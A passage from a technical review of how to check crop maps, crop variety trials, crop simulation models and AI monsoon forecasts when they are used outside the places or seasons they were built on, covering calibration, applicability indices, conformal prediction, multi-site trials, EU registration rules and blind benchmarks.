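Suppose one pass gives a field a 90% chance of being maize and a 10% chance of being soybeans, and the next pass gives the reverse. Each pass has a confidence of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Disagreement between passes therefore raises the entropy of the average even when every pass is confident. Two passes that both gave 50–50 would also produce an average with an entropy of 0.69, so this measure can't show whether the passes disagreed or each pass was uncertain.

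Kolluru and colleagues count eight successes for entropy, which rose out of season at all eight sites, and one for ordinary confidence. The comparison is uneven because they judged entropy by whether it rose and confidence by whether the calibration error stayed level. Mean confidence also fell, as it should, at all eight sites. Its fall tracked the loss of accuracy slightly better (rank correlation 0.69) than the rise in entropy did (0.52), though eight sites are too few to separate the two measures. Each pass gave the same class as the ordinary model for at least 98% of pixels, so most of the rise in entropy probably came from flatter probabilities within each pass, which ordinary confidence also reflects.

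A larger difficulty is that no single entropy threshold would work for every site. Kearney's wrong-season entropy was 0.76, lower than the right-season entropy of six other sites. A threshold low enough to flag Kearney's wrong-season map would also flag nearly every good map.

The measure may be more useful for comparing dates at one place. At every site, the right season had lower entropy and higher confidence, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. A user with no labels could run the model on several sets of dates and keep the set with the lowest entropy, although Kolluru and colleagues didn't test this. This method would not have shown that the best map of Giurgiu was still wrong for more than half the pixels.

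### Adjustments that need no retraining

Two of the study's adjustments leave the model unchanged. One of them, merging the 13 classes into 10, raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average and macro F1 from 0.24 to 0.31. But Kolluru and colleagues chose the merges by comparing the model's output with the reference maps of the same 37 sites, so this fix depended on local labels and its gains may be somewhat overstated.

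The other adjustment is to the spacing between image dates. Across 20 sites and 818 combinations of dates, growing-season images taken 15 days apart gave an accuracy of 0.49. Accuracy peaked at 0.60 at 75 days and changed little between 45 and 90. The best spacing was 75 days for maize and soybeans, 90 for wheat and mixed farming, and 60 at the two cotton and sorghum sites. Choosing dates this way requires a local crop calendar but no field labels. It is harder for someone who needs a map during the season, because the later images don't exist yet.

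### Attempts to correct the confidence itself

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to make models' confidence reliable again after a shift in the input data. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, eight of them geospatial and most of the others pretrained on ordinary photographs. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

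On clean images, the geospatial and photographic models were equally accurate and almost equally well calibrated. At the middle level of cloud, the average accuracy of all 16 models fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Calibration error rose to 0.40 for the geospatial models and 0.24 for the photographic ones, nearly always because the models were overconfident. The models that were best calibrated on clean images were no more likely than chance to be the best calibrated under cloud.

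None of the usual remedies worked well. Temperature scaling softens a network's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled clean data. It left the geospatial models' calibration error under cloud at 0.40. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped a little at the middle level, but for Prithvi it made calibration worse at the heaviest level. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also tried setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The resulting gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the corruption worsened, because the wrong predictions also had high confidence scores.

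Lehmann and colleagues tested with artificial cloud rather than images from a foreign country, and they never fine-tuned the pretrained networks, so their figures may not apply to a model like Kolluru's. Both tests did show overconfidence, which developers seldom look for. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found none that measured calibration.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a place is

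Another approach ignores the model's confidence and measures how far each new pixel lies from the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, use this to draw the area of applicability, where the error measured in cross-validation should hold on average. Their dissimilarity index works as follows:

1. Subtract the training mean from each input and divide by the training standard deviation.
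2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an irrelevant input counts for little.
3. Find d, the distance from the new pixel to the nearest training point, using these weighted inputs.
4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training points: DI = d / d̄.
5. Compute the index for every training point too, measuring to the nearest point in a different cross-validation fold, and take a threshold from these values. Pixels above the threshold fall outside the area of applicability.

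Meyer and Pebesma recommended the 95th percentile as the threshold. The default is now the largest training value that isn't an outlier, according to *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025). Outliers are values that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Suppose a yield model has two predictors. Rainfall has a training mean of 600 mm, a standard deviation of 100 mm and an importance of 2. Peak NDVI has a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 and an importance of 1. A new district has 900 mm of rain and a peak NDVI of 0.7, which are 3 and 1 standard deviations above the mean, so its weighted values are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1. The nearest training field has 750 mm of rain and the same NDVI, so its weighted values are 3 and 1, and the distance d between the two is 3. If d̄ is 2.7,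 the district's index is 3/2.7, or 1.11. If the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training index values are 0.10 and 0.30, the threshold can't exceed 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60, so the district is outside.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the index on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. In the one they show in detail, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The spread of predictions across the random forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, had a different pattern from the true error. Far from the training data, the trees can all give similar predictions because there are no data there to make them differ.

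The threshold also determines the area to which each accuracy figure applies. When training points were clustered, random cross-validation gave an optimistic error estimate of 0.021, but this was close to the true error of 0.024 within its small area of applicability around the clusters. Withholding whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.039 and a much larger area of applicability, where the true error was 0.043.

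Schumacher and colleagues point out that a single stray training point is enough for the index to class its surroundings as familiar. They therefore count how many training points lie within the threshold distance. In their simulation with clustered data, this count explained 71% of the variation in the true error inside the area of applicability, compared with 40% for the index. On a map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon was well inside the area but had very few similar training points.

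In these simulations, the mapped quantity was an exact function of climate, so unfamiliar conditions caused most of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between unfamiliar conditions and error where the inputs are poor predictors, as they were for African maize yields. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) already uses the method to mark where else in the Carpathian Mountains a forest model might apply.

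Calculating the index requires the training inputs, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. The calculation doesn't use labels, so a pixel's index stays the same if the mix of crops changes or if the relation between the inputs and the true values changes. For example, a dry summer in Chakravarty's irrigated counties may closely resemble one in the rain-fed training counties and so get a low index.

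### Distances between whole regions

Zhang and colleagues compare regions instead of pixels, using optimal transport. With equal numbers of images from two regions, the method pairs each image in one with an image in the other so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible. The average difference is then the distance between the regions. In general,

distance = the minimum of Σ πᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

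where πᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that pairs image i with image j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that pair. Linnenbrink's W for matching test distances is the same calculation with one number per point. Here, the cost can combine the difference between two images with the difference between their locations.

The method can use coordinates alone. A location encoder, a model pretrained to match coordinates with pictures of the place, turns each coordinate into a list of numbers describing what the place tends to look like. For satellite images of buildings and land use in 25 countries, distances between countries computed with one such encoder had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy lost when a model trained in one country was used in another. The correlation was 0.46 for distances computed from the images and 0.24 for distances in kilometres. The encoder's distances explained 41%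 of the variation in loss between pairs of countries, which is enough to rank possible sources of training data but not to forecast a map's accuracy. In tests with photographs, training on the countries closest by these distances always gave better results than training on countries picked at random.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could expect a model trained in the United States to transfer reliably to Canada and Australia. That may be true for the geotagged Flickr photographs they used to compute their distances. But Prithvi, fine-tuned on American fields, had its lowest macro F1 in Canada. A distance computed from coordinates is also the same in January as in July, so it would have been zero for both maps of Urbana. A distance computed from the images would probably have detected that failure. Neither distance can detect a concept shift. The image-based distance also can't separate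 label shift from covariate shift, because a different mix of crops changes the images too.

### Tests for a change in the images

Shift detectors use a statistical test to check whether new images come from the same distribution as the training images. One common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between an image feature's cumulative distributions in the training and new images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared detectors from three free software libraries on aerial photographs. Their smallest classifier was 98% accurate on photographs from its own collection and 84% on those from another.

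The tests that compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally detected the change more often as the batches grew. Methods that scored one photograph at a time were much weaker. Given one photograph from each collection, they ranked the unfamiliar one higher 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold that flagged 95% of the unfamiliar photographs would also have flagged more than 80% of the familiar ones.

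The sensitivity of the batch tests is itself a problem for mapmakers. Any two regions differ somewhat, and a satellite map has millions of pixels, so a good test will almost certainly detect a shift whether or not the model still works. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found this problem with supply-chain data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight prediction tasks, but the drop in how often the model's list of possible answers contained the right one ranged from under 1% to over 70%. The strength of the detected shift had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the size of this drop. In the tasks where the model failed worst, entropy fell, the opposite of what happened with Prithvi.

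Shift detectors need no local labels, only images from the place where the model was trained and the place where it is used. They can't detect a change in how images relate to labels (concept shift) if the images themselves stay the same. When the images do change (covariate shift), detectors can't distinguish a harmless change from one that severely reduces the model's accuracy.

### Conformal prediction sets

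Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. For a crop classifier and a target of 90%, the simplest version might use 99 labelled fields that the model didn't train on. For each field, the user computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true crop, and then takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for any new field contains every crop with a probability of at least 0.15. The set will contain the true crop at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, as long as the new field is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them.

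A field abroad isn't exchangeable with fields at home. At Kearney, the average pixel wrongly classified as "other" had a probability of 0.77 on that class, leaving 0.23 for the remaining twelve. At most one of those could reach 0.15, so the prediction set would be short and would often omit the correct class. Even at home, the coverage guarantee is only an average, and *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to mapmaking, warns that coverage can be right overall but arbitrarily poor in particular places.

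Recent tests confirm the problem. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses satellite images of land use, with 69% of the training data from Europe and the Americas. Prediction sets calibrated on those regions had lower coverage in their worst region than sets calibrated on regions with little data. The paper's own method maintained coverage in every region, but it uses labels from each one. In *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026), all four methods fell short of their 90% coverage target when every monitoring station in a US state was missing from the data.

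Weighting can help if the shift is a covariate shift. The user weights each calibration case by how much more probable its image is in the new country than in the calibration data. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests this on satellite estimates of household wealth, withholding one country at a time. Each method was meant to keep its error rate within the permitted level in at least 95% of trials. Three existing methods exceeded that level in 19% to 29% of trials, and the new weighted method did so in 1.6%, with intervals about 13% wider. This is the best result for any method here that uses no labels from the new country. However, it covers only 747 of 1,800 trials (200 for each of nine countries), because the test excluded trials in which the withheld country's images overlapped too little with the others', as would happen with a place that looks entirely new.

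*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) chooses, for each new case, the source region with the most similar training data. The method's guarantee is approximate, so coverage may fall slightly short of the target, but the new region doesn't have to be a simple mixture of the source regions. The paper states that the method assumes the relation between inputs and labels is the same everywhere. If that relation changes, which is called concept shift, neither this method nor the weighted one keeps its guarantee, and the change can't be detected from the images.

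### Using alarms to decide where to test

An alarm can reduce the amount of local testing needed and show where to start, but it can't replace that testing. A strong alarm is reason enough for the mapmaker to leave a district off the map or change the image dates before release. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because every method above can miss a concept shift, even when several are combined. *SHRUG-FM* (2025) withholds predictions using three signals together (unusual terrain or land cover, unusual embeddings and the model's own uncertainty), but all three come from the inputs and the model.

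A few local labels can provide an estimate of coverage, which the alarms do not. In the study of monitoring stations, the researchers used half of the stations in each withheld region, at least eight, to estimate coverage at the other half. In two of three groups of regions, the average estimate was within one percentage point of actual coverage. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), which tests cropland maps in a single state, still calls for a probability sample of the target area before such a map is used in practice.

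Schumacher and colleagues, like Meyer and Pebesma before them, suggest sending field teams to places unlike the training data. But always going where the warning signal is strongest can waste visits. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026) describes a planner that picked inspection sites where predictions disagreed most. When it could choose from the whole scene, it picked land outside the labelled area, and screening out unfamiliar pixels only partly solved the problem. A crop survey run this way might make many visits to places without crops, such as quarries and car parks.

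Visiting only the suspicious places would also make the map look worse than it is. Surveyors can avoid this by visiting random points inside and outside the area of applicability and weighting the results by area, as auditors of cropland maps do. The visits inside are necessary because only they could reveal a concept shift where the images look familiar.

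## Multi-site crop trials and blind tests of crop models

Plant breeders have much the same problem as mapmakers, because they develop a variety at a few research stations and farmers then sow it under conditions the breeders never saw. Before selling a new variety, breeders therefore grow it beside existing ones at many sites over several years. These trials cost far more than withholding part of a dataset, but they test the variety in real fields.

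### When the best variety depends on the place

The trials need many sites because varieties can change rank from one place to another. Breeders call this genotype-by-environment interaction. A genotype is a variety or breeding line, and an environment is usually one site in one year. The basic model is

yᵢⱼ = μ + gᵢ + eⱼ + (ge)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the yield of variety i in environment j, μ is the overall average, gᵢ is the variety's effect, eⱼ is the environment's effect and εᵢⱼ is measurement error. The interaction, (ge)ᵢⱼ, is what the variety gains or loses in that particular environment. If it were always zero, the gap between two varieties would be the same everywhere and breeders could choose between them at a single site.

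Here is an invented example, in tonnes per hectare:

| | Wet site | Dry site | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Variety B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Average | 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 |

A's effect is 6.0 − 5.75 = +0.25, and the dry site's effect is 3.5 − 5.75 = −2.25. From those effects alone, A would yield 3.75 at the dry site, but it yields 3, so its interaction there is −0.75. A breeder who went by the average would recommend A everywhere, and farmers at the dry site would harvest a quarter less than they would with B.

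Breeders worry most about such reversals of rank, or crossover interactions, according to *Spatial analysis to support geographic targeting of genotypes to environments*. Many occur in real trials. The table shows the four highest-yielding lines of durum wheat at five Ethiopian sites, as ranked by a statistical model in *Multivariate analyses of Ethiopian durum wheat revealed stable and high yielding genotypes*.

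| Site | Average yield (t/ha) | Top four lines |
|---|---|---|
| Chefe Donsa | 8.4 | G413, G416, G415, G151 |
| Sinana | 8.2 | G292, G390, G393, G397 |
| Kulumsa | 7.8 | G169, G420, G102, G279 |
| Akaki | 4.9 | G169, G420, G413, G415 |
| Holeta | 4.3 | G413, G416, G415, G393 |

Average yield would have been a poor basis for a breeder to group the sites at Sinana, Kulumsa, Chefe Donsa and Holeta. Sinana and Kulumsa had similar average yields but shared none of their top four lines. Chefe Donsa and Holeta had the same top three lines, although the average yield at Chefe Donsa was almost twice as high.

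A trait can help a crop in one dry place and hurt it in another. *Improving drought tolerance in maize* gives the example of water-use efficiency, which can raise yields in very dry environments but lower the potential yield under mild drought.

### Choosing and weighting the trial sites

Breeders develop a variety for a target population of environments, the set of environments in which farmers will grow it. This is the breeder's version of a prediction domain. *Tackling G × E × M interactions to close on-farm yield-gaps* credits the concept of a target population to the geneticist Comstock and treats trials as samples from it. Breeders usually take these samples by running trials across a defined area for several years. Varieties should perform similarly across the environments in one target population, according to *Multi-environment Genomic Selection in Rice Elite Breeding Lines*, so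 a country with wet and dry regions may need more than one target population. Breeders working on drought start with rainfall, temperature, how much water the soil can hold and the crop's growth stage when the water runs out.

The trials also need the right mix of environments. If a share p of farms resemble the wet site in the invented example, A's average advantage over B is

2p − 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1

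which is positive only when p is above one third. A trial network with equal numbers of wet and dry sites favours A by half a tonne. If only 20% of farms are wet, B is better on average by 0.4 tonnes, and the trials have picked the wrong variety for the region as a whole. *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population* works through a similar case by varying how common two environments are in the trials and on farms. The breeder can correct the mistake by giving the wet results a weight of 0.2 and the dry results a weight of 0.8, much as auditors of cropland maps weight their test points by area. As with maps, though, weighting can't make up for a missing condition, so the network needs at least some dry sites.

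More sites can't replace more years. With s sites, y years and r plots per trial, and the same sites every year, the error variance of a variety's average yield is roughly

σ²(site)/s + σ²(year)/y + σ²(site and year)/(s × y) + σ²(plot)/(s × y × r)

The first three terms come from the variety's interactions with the site, with the year and with the combination of both. A wet spring may favour one variety at every site, so adding sites doesn't shrink the year term. Suppose the four variances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with two plots per trial. A hundred sites in one year give a standard error of about 0.23 tonnes per hectare. Five sites over two years give about the same standard error with 20 plots per variety instead of 200. Testing a map on thousands of points from a single season has the same weakness as testing a variety at a hundred sites in one year.

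Small public breeding programmes often struggle to sample their target population well. The population also shifts with the climate, so trials from past years may contain too few of the hot or dry seasons that farmers will face.

### Official trials before sale

In the European Union, companies generally can't sell seed of the main field crops based only on a breeder's own trials. A national authority must first register the variety, which requires a test of its value for cultivation and use. The test compares the candidate with varieties already on that country's register. The authority judges yield, disease resistance, quality and other characteristics as a whole, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. National offices typically run the trials for two or three seasons.

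The EU is replacing the directives that govern variety testing. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in June 2026, and the member states' representatives approved the final text, the Council of the EU's *Regulation on plant reproductive material* (2026), on 8 July. The Council and the European Parliament still had to adopt it formally. The regulation would apply four years after entering into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal on plant material rules, balancing biodiversity and innovation* (2026), so the present directives should remain in use until at least 2030.

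The new text renames the test "value for sustainable cultivation and use" and keeps it mandatory for agricultural crops other than turf grasses, and for potatoes and vines. The European Parliament's *Production and marketing of plant reproductive material* explains that the Commission had proposed extending the test to vegetables and fruit trees. The final version leaves them out. It also sets a slightly lower standard, requiring "an improvement" over registered varieties where the proposal required a "clear improvement".

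The article that defines the test does not specify a number of sites or seasons. It lets the Commission set minimum requirements, and national rules apply until it does. The national authority is responsible for the examination but can work with outside organisations, and the preamble describes breeders as qualified to carry it out. Using breeders would save money, but they have an interest in the result, so the authority would need to supervise them closely.

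National registers will have to list rejected and withdrawn applications, which should make it easier to count how many candidates fail. The count will understate how much the trials filter out, because breeders drop many weak lines before applying. It will also include some varieties rejected for other reasons, such as not being distinct from existing ones.

The value test meets all the conditions for catching a failure before harm. It normally comes before the variety goes on sale, it measures the crop in the field, and the authority can refuse registration. But it doesn't have to cover every country where the seed is sold, because companies may sell a variety throughout the Union once it is on one country's register. A company could therefore sell a wheat in Portugal that had outperformed the registered varieties only in Finland. Seed companies have commercial reasons to run local trials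 first, and farmers can ask for the results, but the value test doesn't require local trials.

### Two objections to official trials

Trial plots usually get better management than ordinary fields, with fertiliser and spraying at the right time. Food Ingredients First reports that Arche Noah, an Austrian seed-conservation association, complains that official tests under the new rules will still use pesticides and synthetic fertilisers instead of low-input conditions. The objection holds where management changes the ranking of varieties, as water did in the invented example. If good management adds a tonne to every variety's yield, the trial still picks the best one. Only trials under ordinary farm conditions can show where the ranking changes.

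The new text partly addresses this. It lists yield under low-input conditions among the characteristics to assess, but only "as appropriate", and it requires varieties bred for organic farming to be tested under organic conditions, with some exceptions.

Testing also delays good varieties as well as bad ones. The delay does more harm when the weather and plant diseases are changing, because the existing varieties get worse while farmers wait. The Council of the EU gives this as a reason to allow limited sales of some varieties before registration is complete. Farmers who buy that seed would get it sooner but without the protection of a finished test.

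### Wheat models on unseen sites and years

A crop simulation model calculates a plant's development day by day from weather, soil and the farmer's management. Modellers calibrate it by adjusting its parameters, such as the number of cold days wheat needs before it can flower, until the output matches field records. Many then evaluate the model on the same records or on other years at the same sites, which makes the error look too small. In a blind test, the organisers withhold the evaluation records until the modellers submit their predictions.

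Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues ran two blind tests of wheat phenology predictions. *How well do crop modeling groups predict wheat phenology* (2021) reports the French test, and *Multi-model evaluation of phenology prediction for wheat in Australia* (2021) reports the Australian one. They recruited modeling groups for the Australian test partly through the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP), an international network whose members run different models on the same cases. Each group received field records for the calibration sites and calibrated its model in its usual way. For the test sites, it received only weather, soil and management data. The calibration and test data had no sites or years in common.

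| | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling groups | 27 | 28 |
| Calibration cases | 14 | 24 |
| Test cases | 8, from 5 sites and 2 years | 18, from 6 sites and 1 year |
| Median group's average error | 6 days | 9 days |
| Range between groups | 3 to 13 days | 6 to 20 days |
| Error of the median prediction | about 3 days | 7 days |
| Better than a temperature sum | 90% of predictions | 68% of groups |
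| Spread between models | 8.0 days | 11.9 days |
| Spread between groups using the same model | 5.6 days | 4.3 days |

The temperature sum is a simple alternative to a crop model. It adds up the average temperature of each day after sowing and predicts that the crop will reach a growth stage when the total matches the average for that stage in the calibration data. For heading in Apache, a common French variety, that total is 1,620 degree-days. In Australia, about a third of the groups did no better than this sum, although their models also included day length, winter cold and sometimes drought.

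French farmers time their second and third nitrogen applications by the two growth stages in the test, the start of stem elongation and heading. The best group's three-day error is about the same as the uncertainty in observing stem elongation, but a 13-day error could lead farmers to apply fertiliser nearly two weeks early or late.

Dry soil at sowing may have caused part of the difficulty in Australia. The groups didn't know how wet the soil was, and some models predicted that the seed would take up to 107 days to sprout. Nearly all the groups in the French test also took part in the Australian one, and their rankings in the two tests agreed only loosely (Kendall's τ = 0.31). For two groups picked at random, the one that did better in France also did better in Australia about two times in three.

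In France, the spread between groups using the same model was 70% as large as the spread between different models, even though every group had the same calibration data. The groups had chosen different parameters to adjust and different values for the rest. The figure is rough because only three models had more than one group using them. The finding still matters for evaluations in general, because a published score for a model evidently doesn't tell a new user what error to expect.

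Blind tests can also show that earlier evaluations were too favourable. A 2008 study reported a typical error (RMSE) of only four days for wheat in Western Australia, but its modellers had adjusted the model partly to the same data. The best group in the blind Australian test had an RMSE of nine days. The sites differed, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gap.

Both tests were easier than a move to a new region. The modellers had calibration data from the same wheat-growing areas as the test sites, a situation Wallach and colleagues call interpolation. In France, three of the calibration cases and two of the test cases came from five neighbouring sites that shared one weather station. The years differed, but the soils and climate were probably similar. All the Australian test cases came from 2012, so the result for new weather there depends on one season.

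AgMIP's wheat modellers had attempted a harder test in a 2015 study led by Asseng. They received detailed measurements for one sowing date and had to simulate crops sown on other dates, including some that were artificially heated. This comes closer to testing how a model will perform in a hotter climate. Groups that fitted the calibration data well also tended to do well in the French and Australian tests, but Wallach and colleagues caution that this may not hold when conditions differ greatly from those in the calibration data. A ministry therefore can't choose a model for an unfamiliar region just by its fit to old records.

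Neither of Wallach's tests stopped a poor model from reaching farmers. The papers identify the groups only by number, because groups using the same model got different results and naming the models would have been misleading. That is fair, but a farm adviser can't look up whether a particular tool's predictions were off by three days or 13. The more useful finding for advisers is that in both countries, the median of all the groups' predictions was almost as accurate as the best group's. An adviser with several models can therefore use their median without knowing which one is best.

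### Separating new varieties from new environments

Breeders increasingly use genomic prediction, which estimates a line's yield from its DNA before anyone has grown it widely. It lets them predict the results of the many trials they can't afford. *Reaction norm modeling of high‐dimensional genomic and environmental data improves prediction accuracy* uses data on 3,200 winter wheat lines and 25 environments in North Carolina. No environment had more than 419 lines, so at least 87% of the possible combinations of line and environment have no yield measurement.

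A test of genomic prediction has to specify what is new, and breeders usually distinguish four cases:

| | Environment already in the data | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Line already in the data** | Filling gaps in existing trials | Predicting how a known line will do next year or at another site |
| **New line** | Predicting how an untested line would have done in past trials | Predicting an untested line in an untested environment |

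Random cross-validation mostly tests predictions for crop lines and environments already in the training data, which is usually the easiest case. A good score there is weak evidence of how well a model predicts new lines in new environments, the case that matters when releasing a new variety somewhere new. Withholding a whole country when training a crop map also tests a new environment, but crop maps have no equivalent of a new line.

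One way to predict a known variety's yield in a new environment is to use a reaction norm, a line that relates the variety's yield to the quality of the environment. Tolley, Brito and colleagues (2023) used this approach for maize in *Genomic prediction and association mapping of maize grain yield in multi-environment trials*. In the invented example, A gains 1.33 tonnes for each extra tonne in the site's average yield, and B gains 0.67. Their reaction norms cross at an average of 5 tonnes per hectare, so the method would predict a higher yield from A at any site above that. The method works if the measure of quality captures whatever changes the ranking. Average yield wouldn't have worked for the Ethiopian wheat, because Sinana and Kulumsa were about equally productive but had different best wheat lines.

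### The Genomes to Fields maize contest

The largest public test of this kind is a contest run by Genomes to Fields, a project that has grown thousands of maize hybrids across North America since 2014. Washburn, Varela and colleagues (2024) report on the first round in *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition*. Teams trained models on 4,683 hybrids in 217 environments from 2014 to 2021 and predicted the yields of 548 hybrids in 26 environments in 2022. Only 8% of those 548 hybrids had been in earlier trials. The year was new to every model, but the winning team noted that all the locations had appeared before, so the contest didn't test prediction at new locations.

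Of 128 registered teams, 30 submitted predictions. The organisers computed the RMSE in each environment and averaged the results. The table also has the average correlation between predicted and measured yields within an environment, which shows how well a team could tell good hybrids from bad ones.

| Place | Team | Average RMSE (t/ha) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLAC | 2.329 | 0.357 |
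| 2 | igorkf | 2.345 | undefined |
| 3 | phenomaize | 2.374 | 0.238 |
| 5 | CGM | 2.391 | 0.353 |
| 15 | AllModelsAreWrong | 2.646 | 0.272 |

The winner's error was about 23% of the average yield. The team in second place had used no genetic data. Its correlation is undefined, almost certainly because it predicted the same yield for every hybrid at a site, so its model couldn't help anyone choose between hybrids. It did well because of how RMSE works. At any one site,

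MSE = (error in the site's average)² + average squared error in the hybrids' differences from that average

Suppose a team's prediction of a site's average yield is off by 1.5 tonnes, and the hybrids' yields there have a standard deviation of 1.7 tonnes. If the team predicts the same yield for every hybrid, its RMSE is √(1.5² + 1.7²), or 2.27 tonnes. Adding genetic predictions with a correlation of 0.36, scaled as well as possible, would lower the RMSE only to 2.18, while halving the error in the site's average would lower it to 1.86. The winning team understood this and modelled the site averages separately from the genetics.

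Washburn and colleagues recommended scoring future contests by correlation if the aim is breeding, and the organisers did so in the next round. *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams had to predict the yields of 1,063 hybrids at 23 locations, and the highest average correlation won. Correlation ignores any constant bias, which does no harm to a breeder choosing among hybrids, but a grain buyer planning storage would need the actual yields.

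The first contest was also less blind than Wallach's tests, because each team could submit five times and saw its score after each attempt. The feedback seems to have helped little, since 54% of teams did worse on their final submission than on their first.

The teams' predictions clustered too closely around the average. Nearly every team underestimated the highest-yielding site, in Wisconsin, and two sites, in Iowa and Nebraska, yielded less than the teams had expected. Farmers and insurers need warning of unusually low yields, which an average over 26 environments can hide.

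The contest measured only error. It opened in November 2022, after the growing season, and no seed company had to withdraw a hybrid because of the results. The teams had the season's actual weather, as did the modellers in Wallach's tests. A farmer choosing seed in spring doesn't have it, so the error in real use would probably be larger. The benchmark for Indian monsoon forecasts was closer to a farmer's situation, because it scored predictions of the weather itself.

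## Testing AI monsoon forecasts before sending them to Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers have no irrigation and depend on one rainy season of about four months. They must decide when to sow before they know whether the first rain will last. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, Arun Shanker of India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture says that when a forecast wrongly predicts an early start to the season, seedlings die and the farmer has to sow again with part of the season gone.

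In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of when lasting rain would begin in their area. The forecasts came partly from two AI weather models built for global use. Beforehand, a research team tested six AI models specifically on how well they predicted the start of lasting rain (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*).

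### Why a global score says little about sowing

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather over the whole globe. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state usually six hours later. An algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce its average error worldwide. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a 30-day forecast takes about 120 steps.

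India covers less than 1% of the Earth's surface, so a model can forecast Indian rain badly and still have a low global error. Standard tests also tend to focus on regions outside the tropics and to score large-scale quantities, such as the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, while a farmer in central India needs to know when rain will come to one place. Masiwal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some one-day forecasts for low-income countries were less accurate than seven-day forecasts for rich ones.

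The training data are a further problem. Compared with Indian rain gauges, ERA5 has too little rain in the northwest and too much in the southeast around the start of the monsoon. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore still be wrong about Indian rain. (NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, learned its rainfall from satellite estimates, which have smaller errors of the same kind.)

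### How the benchmark worked

The test used India's own rainfall records:

1. The team took daily rainfall from 1,380 gauging stations of the India Meteorological Department (IMD) and averaged it over squares about 400 km wide. Ten squares cover the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India.
2. They defined onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that square.
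3. They ran each model twice a week from early May until the real onset and looked for an onset 1–15 days ahead and 16–30 days ahead.
4. As a baseline, they used each square's average onset date from 1901 to 2024, which many farmers know roughly from experience.

The definition simplifies one that agronomists already used, which also requires that no ten-day dry spell follow within 30 days, because such a spell can kill seedlings. Checking for dry spells in a forecast issued 15 days ahead would require about 45 days of predicted rainfall, which is beyond any current model. The team instead ignored all rain before 2 June, the median date the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip. This removes about 74% of the false starts, but it also rules out a real onset in May.

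The fixed schedule matters because many studies start their forecasts a few days before an onset whose date they already know. A model tested that way has no chance to raise a false alarm three weeks early. In this invented example of the 1–15 day test, the real onset is 18 June:

| Forecast issued | Days covered | Onset in the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 29 May–12 June | None | Correct |
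| 1 June | 2–16 June | 10 June | False alarm, 8 days off |
| 4 June | 5–19 June | None | Miss |
| 8 June | 9–23 June | 16 June | Correct, 2 days off |

An onset forecast counts as correct if it is within three days of the real date (five days at the longer range). The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the total of false alarms and correct forecasts of no onset, which is 1/2 here. The miss rate is misses divided by the number of forecasts whose period contained the real onset, also 1/2. The average date error is (8 + 2)/2 = 5 days, which leaves out the miss on 4 June. A model that rarely forecasts an onset can therefore have a small date error, so the team also counted the years in which a model never forecast one.

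### Using the years before satellites

Each square has only one onset a year. Most of the AI models were trained on data up to about 2018, which left six unseen monsoons, from 2019 to 2024. AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), was trained on data up to 2022, which left only two.

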